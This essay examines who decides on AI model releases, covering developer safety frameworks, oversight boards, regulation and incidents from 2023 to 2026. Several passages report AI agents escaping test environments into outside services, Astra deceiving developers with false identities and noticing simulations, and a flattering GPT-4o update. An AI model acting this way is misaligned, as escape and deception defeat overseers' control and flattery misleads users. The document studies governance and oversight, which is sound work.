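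The independence of the evidence also depends on who employs the people collecting it. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes a reorganisation at OpenAI after the release of GPT-5.6. The head of safety left, and the safety department moved under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. It may well do so, and engineers who join early can fix problems that a later reviewer could only report. But the change also brings the people who check a decision closer to those who carry it out, and Fama and Jensen advised separating them.

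### Which version of OpenAI's framework is in force

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework was no longer enough. The announcement followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and release. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

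The April 2025 version nevertheless appears to have remained in force. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it on 1 September to classify Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said on 28 September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by late November.

OpenAI has been changing its practices through blog posts. Its September post proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run for a frontier model that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration because each more capable model may behave in unforeseen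 ways.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews at more points than the framework does. Researchers first train and test a model in isolation, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to the next stage, so letting employees use the model is also a release decision. This is sensible because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer has access to it.

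The November post is less definite about who takes part. OpenAI writes that its judgements at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, while under the 2025 framework the group reviews the relevant reports for every release it covers. The new wording might only reflect the larger number of reviews, most of which would be too routine for a group of senior leaders. It could also leave some important reviews to the teams that want to proceed to the next stage. A new framework would need to specify which reviews must go to the group.

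One rule in the August post gives ordinary staff real power over a model. A system monitors training and test runs and sends its most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses Lund's position at Thiokol, because the people who want to continue have to prove that nothing is wrong.

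A mistaken pause under this rule does little harm, since researchers can usually restart the run, though frequent false alarms would be expensive. The rule applies to activity that monitors can observe, so it would not settle a dispute about whether a finished model is ready for release, but a similar default could work there. If the tester's company could not explain the three runs by the launch date, it would delay the launch.

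### Whether OpenAI's board has the final say

OpenAI has two safety bodies with similar names. The Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders. The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with the company. Сизов (2026) states in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that this committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models.

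Under the 2025 framework, leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports. The full board may reverse a decision or require a different course if it considers this necessary.

The terms of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 give more support to the claim that the committee has the final say. The company needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could change its legal structure, and the terms they obtained let the committee require safeguards, up to and including halting a release. The committee therefore appears to have the last word on stopping a model, but nothing in the framework requires it to approve each one. Reporters who write that it has the final say may lead readers to think that every model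 needs its approval.

The difference between a right to stop releases and a duty to approve them can be large. Suppose the chief executive and the committee, judging independently, would each wrongly approve 20% of unsafe models. If the committee had to approve every release, 4% of unsafe models would get through. If it examined one release in four, 16% would. The committee would also hold back some safe models. If each refuses 10% of safe models, OpenAI would wrongly hold back 19% of them when the committee examines every release and about 12% when it examines a quarter. These figures are invented, but they show that the committee's influence depends heavily on how many releases it examines.

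The committee's decisions also depend on what its members are told. Aldrich and Moore had the authority to stop Challenger's launch but did not hear about the O-ring dispute. The framework lets the committee demand information, but someone on it has to know what to ask for, and expertise helps with that. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the company that develops the models.

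In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes the committee's role as overseeing risk management, which fits the framework better than the phrase "final say". He also writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is only one member, but someone who says this publicly before he starts is unlikely to approve things just to be agreeable.

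The restructuring left an ambiguity in the framework. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that "the Board" could reverse a decision, but the Foundation and OpenAI Group now each have a board. The committee belongs to the Foundation, so the power to reverse decisions presumably does too. It would be better to settle this in advance than during a dispute five days before a launch.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

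Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first from September 2023. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Three revisions followed, the last, version 3.3, on 26 May.

The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required the company to have a responsible scaling officer, a staff member in charge of making the policy work. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether to release a model. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust.

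The second signature adds little if both people rely on the same report, and an employee who disagrees with the chief executive may find it hard to refuse to sign. The board and the Trust had a right to be told before a release, which gave them a chance to object but no veto.

Under the 2026 rewrite, both the board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what already exists. For example, if a new model could help criminals write damaging software but a competitor already sells one that does so equally well, the new model adds little risk, even though the overall risk may be unacceptable.

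This is the argument most open to abuse, because if each developer points to the others' releases, all of them can lower their standards without any of them appearing to have increased the risk. It is therefore sensible to require two more bodies to agree before Anthropic may use it, particularly as the Trust's members do not profit from a launch. OpenAI attaches conditions to the same argument but leaves the decision with its leadership. GovAI adds that Anthropic can use its Risk Reports to state publicly that the whole industry's risk is too high, even when it decides to proceed.

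The veto applies only if someone classifies the decision as one that depends on marginal risk. An executive convinced that the model's overall risk was acceptable would not need the extra approvals. He might be right, but he would have a reason to prefer that conclusion.

Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Trust more control over the evidence. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. Anthropic still proposes the reviewers but needs the Trust's approval for its choice. This right of approval may do more good than an occasional veto, because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick agreeable ones.

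Anthropic has also made it easier for employees to object. Its 2025 policy already let them report possible breaches anonymously. In March 2026 the company published a revised procedure with more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally may be especially useful to someone like the tester, who does not yet know whether she has found a fault in the model or in the test set-up.

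Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Who decides therefore matters more, because an optional pause happens only if someone chooses it. Judgement also matters more as tests become harder to interpret. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that a model had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, it admitted that such findings were becoming more subjective than it would like.

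### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each score, they quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning. The criteria carry different weights and fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

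Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. Stelling and colleagues compared this with a "peer ceiling" of 75%, the score a company would get if it copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion.

Every company can score well below the peer ceiling. If there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80% and 10% on them while another scored 20% and 70%, each would average 45%, but the peer ceiling would be 75%. So the figure shows that for most of the governance criteria, at least one developer has written something fairly close to what SaferAI wants, but not that any developer governs itself well.

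| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas there are no established methods yet for analysing the risks of advanced AI. If so, a developer could improve its score by writing down who decides and who can stop them, without any scientific progress.

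The median score among the twelve companies for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its responsible scaling officer, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Stelling and colleagues do not single out such a role at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, in which employees who answer to someone outside the product teams check whether the company follows its own rules.

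Many of the commitments in the frameworks are worded as optional. Companies write that they "may consider" a measure or will take it "as appropriate", even for steps as serious as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be practical when the technology is uncertain, but point out that outsiders cannot then tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

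Stelling and colleagues discuss the limits of their scores. The scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. Most importantly, a document may not match what a company does. A developer could score well with an excellent document that nobody reads, or badly because its document is vague, even if its chief safety officer is careful. NASA similarly had several inches of paperwork certifying that Challenger was ready for its fatal 1986 launch.

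The 65 criteria come from a framework by Campos and others, and Campos also helped score the companies. The scores therefore measure how closely each company matches one organisation's idea of good practice. That idea has support from other industries, but no one has shown that AI developers with higher scores make fewer wrong releases. With twelve companies and few serious accidents, it would be hard to show this either way. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

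Companies sometimes report their own departures from their written rules. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several. It had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, but the change also shows that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

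### What laws and agreements require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish these frameworks, including how they manage risks from models that only their own staff use. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size, and it gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments, such as a promise to do whatever is appropriate, because these are hard to violate.

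In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also covers internal governance in more detail than the other rules do. Companies are expected to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring how they are managed, and providing assurance that the process works. The executive who does the monitoring must not also run the research or product work that creates the risk. This is the separation Fama and Jensen describe. The code does not require a committee, however, and a company can comply while one person makes every release decision.

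OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for these two sets of rules. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. A model that might help someone kill a hundred people would fall under the new document, but not under the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

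The legal document names companies, not individuals, as responsible. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland for compliance with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the 2025 framework for how OpenAI decides on releases, and that framework gives the decision to the chief executive. The legal document does not explain what the Irish directors could do if they disagreed with him.

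It does require OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This helps accountability because the company commits to a test before anyone knows the outcome. For example, if OpenAI accepted the risk because it expected a filter to stop dangerous requests, evidence that the filter often fails should lead it to reconsider the decision. OpenAI also has to consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but its permission to sell them does not expire in the meantime.

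OpenAI presents important changes to this legal document to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but does not describe this as a vote. It publishes the changes within 30 days. Its legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary, so the people who wrote the rules have much of the control over changing them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is voluntary. According to NDTV Profit, it cannot be enforced in court, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft did not. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had a board committee, so the external auditor was its more significant promise.

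In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. This addresses the problem of a committee that sees only a summary. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, but no court has yet ruled on that allegation.

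The agreements give the assessors a limited right to publish. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

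The last condition could matter a great deal in a case like the tester's. Apollo could check her logs, but it might not be able to check a remark that her manager had told her to drop the subject. The blog's author welcomes the agreements and considers the four organisations good choices, but argues that the agreements fall short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

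## How AI developers' release decisions were made in practice

Before OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group, it shared a committee for release decisions with Microsoft, its main investor. According to Microsoft, this joint Deployment Safety Board reviews a model when it reaches a capability threshold the two companies have agreed on. The review is supposed to take place before the model is first released or goes into another product. The companies worked out the procedure in 2021, when no law required one, and applied it to models including GPT-4.

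### Two disputes over the joint safety board

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, months before the model's public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the joint board's approval. Microsoft denied that the test had used GPT-4. Kevin Roose, who wrote the Times article, later reported that the company had withdrawn its denial.

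Formally, Microsoft and OpenAI decided together. But Microsoft ran Bing and had the model, so it could start a test alone, and the board could object only if somebody told it about the test. It remains unclear who at Microsoft approved the test.

OpenAI's directors may not have known either. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* cites a press account that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met with them and did not mention the test. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Keach Hagey, who wrote a book about Altman, said in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that he had told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. She said that Helen Toner, a director who works on AI policy, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

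The second dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, has testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the joint board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth. In Hagey's account, Murati had checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such clearance.

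Murati gave this evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and she now runs her own AI company, so she is not a neutral witness. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that in 2023 she pressed the directors to justify Altman's dismissal more fully and wanted him to stay, although she found him deceptive at times. Altman denied in court that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He may also have misunderstood something a lawyer told him.

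Whatever Altman believed, the reviewers had no part in the conversation. Someone who can declare that a model needs no review has more power over that model than any member of the board that would have reviewed it. Murati exposed the mistake by asking the lawyer one question, but she had to think of asking it.

### Outside boards at Google and Axon

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to discuss matters such as face recognition. The council could advise Google but not stop anything. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

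Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment. The council had not met, so it provides no evidence about whether outsiders give good advice on releases. Google had chosen the members without its staff's agreement, and the two sides still disagree about the choice. The staff who signed saw James as hostile to people whom AI might harm, while Google had wanted a range of political views.

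Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an ethics board for about four years. In spring 2022 a majority of its members advised against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company would develop such drones for use in schools.

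Schuett and colleagues write that Axon did this without consulting the board. The members had heard something about it, though, since those who later resigned wrote that they had pleaded with the company to pull back. By 6 June, nine of the eleven members had resigned and Smith had paused the project. He said he had meant to start a public discussion, and regretted that people had left before he could answer their technical questions.

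Axon's ethics board had spent months on the police trial but had not voted on the plan to put drones in schools. The FDA similarly approved aducanumab on grounds that its advisers had never considered. Axon's advisers could at least resign in public. Their resignations may have stopped the project, although many other people had attacked the plan by then, and Smith, Axon's chief executive, might have paused it anyway. Members can also resign only once, and their departure left Axon without most of the people who had been willing to tell it no.

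### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had much more formal power than either of these boards. A non-profit controlled the company, and the non-profit's six directors could dismiss the chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023 four of them did: Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist.

When the board fired Altman, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, Silicon UK reports. By the end of the following Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including board member Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Within five days of the firing, Altman was back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board.

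Toner explained the decision in a podcast interview six months later. She said that the directors were not told in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked, and that he always had a harmless-sounding explanation when they raised concerns. Fortune (2024) quotes her claim that, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board.

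Others have supported some of this. According to Khaleej Times, Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence is not independent of Musk, who was the plaintiff. Piedmont Exedra reports that on one day of the trial, a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on non-profits all suggested that OpenAI was not fulfilling its mission. Musk's lawyers had called the safety employee, and were unlikely to call one who was satisfied with OpenAI.

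The company's account is different. Altman said in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. OpenAI had by then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It found that they had lost trust in him and that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they had acted too fast, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer.

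Both accounts can be largely true. As the law firm WilmerHale found, no single dangerous product seems to have prompted the dismissal. But directors cannot use their powers over safety if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews, even if no product has yet gone wrong. People still disagree about whether Altman misled the directors or they misjudged him, and outsiders have not seen WilmerHale's full report.

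Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors then acted almost without warning. Toner has said they kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Secrecy let them reach a decision, but it also meant that staff and investors first heard of it when it was final, with one vague sentence to justify it.

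Murati told the court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The employees had no vote, but they could destroy the company by leaving, and many of them stood to gain from a share sale that the crisis put in doubt. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over the chief executive, while staff and investors had most of the real authority. Any board with formal power to halt a release may face the same threat if the launch matters enough to the people who would have to stop it.

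### The update that testers thought felt off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, despite a warning from the update's reviewers. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Using these ratings weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery. The updated model did well in automated tests. OpenAI then offered it to a small number of users, compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, and found that the users who tried the update liked it.

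OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model and judge whether it behaves well. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test that measured flattery. The company relied on numbers that looked good over a feeling that some testers could not fully explain, and its review calls this "the wrong call".

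The users' approval was weak evidence, because people would probably like a flattering model as well as a good one. Suppose one update in ten is harmfully flattering, and users approve of 90% of good updates and 80% of flattering ones. Their approval lowers the chance that the update is harmful only from 10% to 9%. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 10% of good updates and 40% of harmful ones. Their unease raises the chance from 9% to about 28%. These figures are invented, but the testers' vague feeling could well have been stronger evidence than the whole user trial.

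The update finished rolling out on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored its use over the weekend and by Sunday decided something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day and could not undo the advice people had already received.

OpenAI then announced that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality would be reasons to block a release, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users try new versions early and to announce even small updates.

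These changes would help a tester whose evidence is as weak as 3 bad runs out of 40. They also lower the standard of proof for holding back an update, so OpenAI will sometimes delay one because of a feeling that turns out to be unfounded. For most updates, the delay is a few days. OpenAI took responsibility for the error as a company, and its review does not name anyone who decided to overrule the testers or say who would approve a model's behaviour in future.

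### Stopping a training run in 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed its own work several times in 2026. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI writes that it immediately paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for certain runs, including those that could execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, and that OpenAI's largest planned runs stayed on hold after the two-week pause.

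The company improved its test security during this time, but not enough (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On 20 September, an agent in a training run was looking for information about a blog post's author. It was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the times from OpenAI's account of the incident:

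| What happened | Time since the agent reached the outside service |
|---|---|
| The monitoring system raised an alert | About 15 minutes |
| A person began to review it | About 18 minutes |
| Staff stopped the run | About 2 hours 50 minutes |
| OpenAI had announced a wider pause | 5 days |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and this alert came in half that time. Nearly nine tenths of the delay came after a person had started looking at the alert. If the alert counted as serious, staff took five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allows.

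Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left people confused about whether it should stop at all. They may have taken this as a sign that the alert wasn't serious, much as a fourth signer may be less careful because three others have signed. An automatic stop is faster than any person, but somebody still needs clear authority to act when it fails. OpenAI revised its procedures afterwards.

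The wider pause covered all other training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When it looked further, it found that other agents had reached the internet in the same way, and that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of these cases. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

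OpenAI did not set an end date for the pause, which would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. Deutschlandfunk's *OpenAI pausiert erneut KI-Training nach Zwischenfall* (2026) notes that OpenAI considered this incident less serious than some earlier ones. Pausing everything after a minor incident is expensive, but by then the company knew that an assumption behind its other runs was false.

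None of these accounts names the person who stopped the run or the person who ordered the wider pause. OpenAI writes "we" for both. Staff on duty probably made the first decision, and someone much more senior the second, but that is a guess.

OpenAI was much slower to tell outsiders about another incident. On 18 June an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and informed the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September. The authorities said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

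### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised, or for telling them accurately what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within those limits and stopping it from giving up when a task became difficult. The new model gave up less than earlier ones did.

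Reporters disagree about whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled Astra 6.1. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, calls it a delay and attributes it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that OpenAI scrapped the launch but would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. If so, the company kept most of the work that had gone into the scrapped version.

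Unlike with Challenger, researchers' concerns evidently reached whoever made the decision, and it went their way, which did not happen with the GPT-4o update. But all three reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole. Jain explained it, and under the 2025 framework it was for Altman or someone he had chosen to make. The reports do not mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone wanted to launch, so it is impossible to tell whether the written procedure worked or a few senior people simply agreed.

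OpenAI's stated reasons are more believable because the decision had downsides for the company. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expects people to call it a publicity stunt, since warnings about dangerous models also make them sound powerful. He points out that many people at AI companies do believe in the dangers, and that investors had begun to react badly to news about safety. Still, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the model was too dangerous to release, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was wrong to hold it back.

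Jackson objects mainly to OpenAI making the decision itself. He thinks it probably made the right choice and deserves credit, but that no private company should be trusted to keep making such decisions. Every company gains from having the best model on the market, and a rival may use the delay to get ahead. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Toner and McCauley had come to a related conclusion after their time on OpenAI's board, arguing that the company's experiment in governing itself was not enough to protect the public without regulation (summarised in Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, 2024).

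Sah and Stiglitz's remark about economies of many firms supports part of this objection, because one company's caution protects the public only until another decides differently. A government reviewer with power over all the companies would solve that problem, but its mistakes would affect all of them, and it would need to know as much about each model as the people who built it. The FDA has had decades to learn how to review drugs and still depended heavily on Biogen's account of aducanumab.

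A reviewer of that kind would also have to deal with models already in use, since holding back OpenAI's newer model did not reduce the risks of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had already been released. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. According to Jackson, it invented false identities to deceive software developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so its behavior elsewhere is harder to predict.

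### The preparedness team

Decisions to withhold a model depend on people whose job is to look for reasons to withhold it. At OpenAI, a preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The company reportedly described the move as streamlining before its public share offering.

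An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, and that all of them report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin admits that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing her own article.

Both sides say that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for separate kinds of risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now has a full view of the risks. OpenAI says that these senior people all report to Jain, who does have that view.

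Specialists may do better work inside the teams that know the subject. But separate groups approved separate parts of the 737 MAX, and the danger came from how those parts combined. Similarly, an AI model's skill at breaking into computers and its ability to improve other models might each look tolerable alone but be dangerous together. If Jain is the only person who regularly sees both assessments, noticing the combined risk depends heavily on how much one executive can read. No one has shown that the change made any particular decision worse.

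### Three dismissed researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter to the company's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

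Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account of the dismissal. The head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. He was told only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

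Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to preserve that ability. According to the letter, senior people knew what he was doing, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

Wang's case was about an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. Because both sets of messages arrived in one inbox, she opened a sensitive one by accident. She writes that she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a press article about new kinds of models that would be harder to monitor, and point out that the article damaged their own work.

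OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and had uncovered a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI encourages staff to raise them, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. They would not give details, saying they generally keep employment matters private.

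The accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. The researchers write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still making up its policies as it went along. A dated copy of the policy and the messages to METR would probably settle whether the rules were clear, but neither side has published them. Both sides have obvious reasons to describe events as they do. The researchers may have broken a real rule while doing what they thought was their job.

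The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. A tester who hears that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, and cannot find out what they did wrong, may decide to keep her doubts about a model to herself. OpenAI could reduce that risk by stating what staff may tell outside safety organisations, which is one of the letter's requests. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang's warning that anyone who raises concerns "could be next, without being told why". So far the evidence for such fear is mostly statements from three people who have left. While the three still worked there, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of frontier AI, so speaking openly was common until then.

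In their letter, the researchers also asked OpenAI not to use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce the details within weeks. The researchers had addressed the letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, but the public reply came from the company's research leaders, who stood by the dismissals.

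## Designing an internal safety review board

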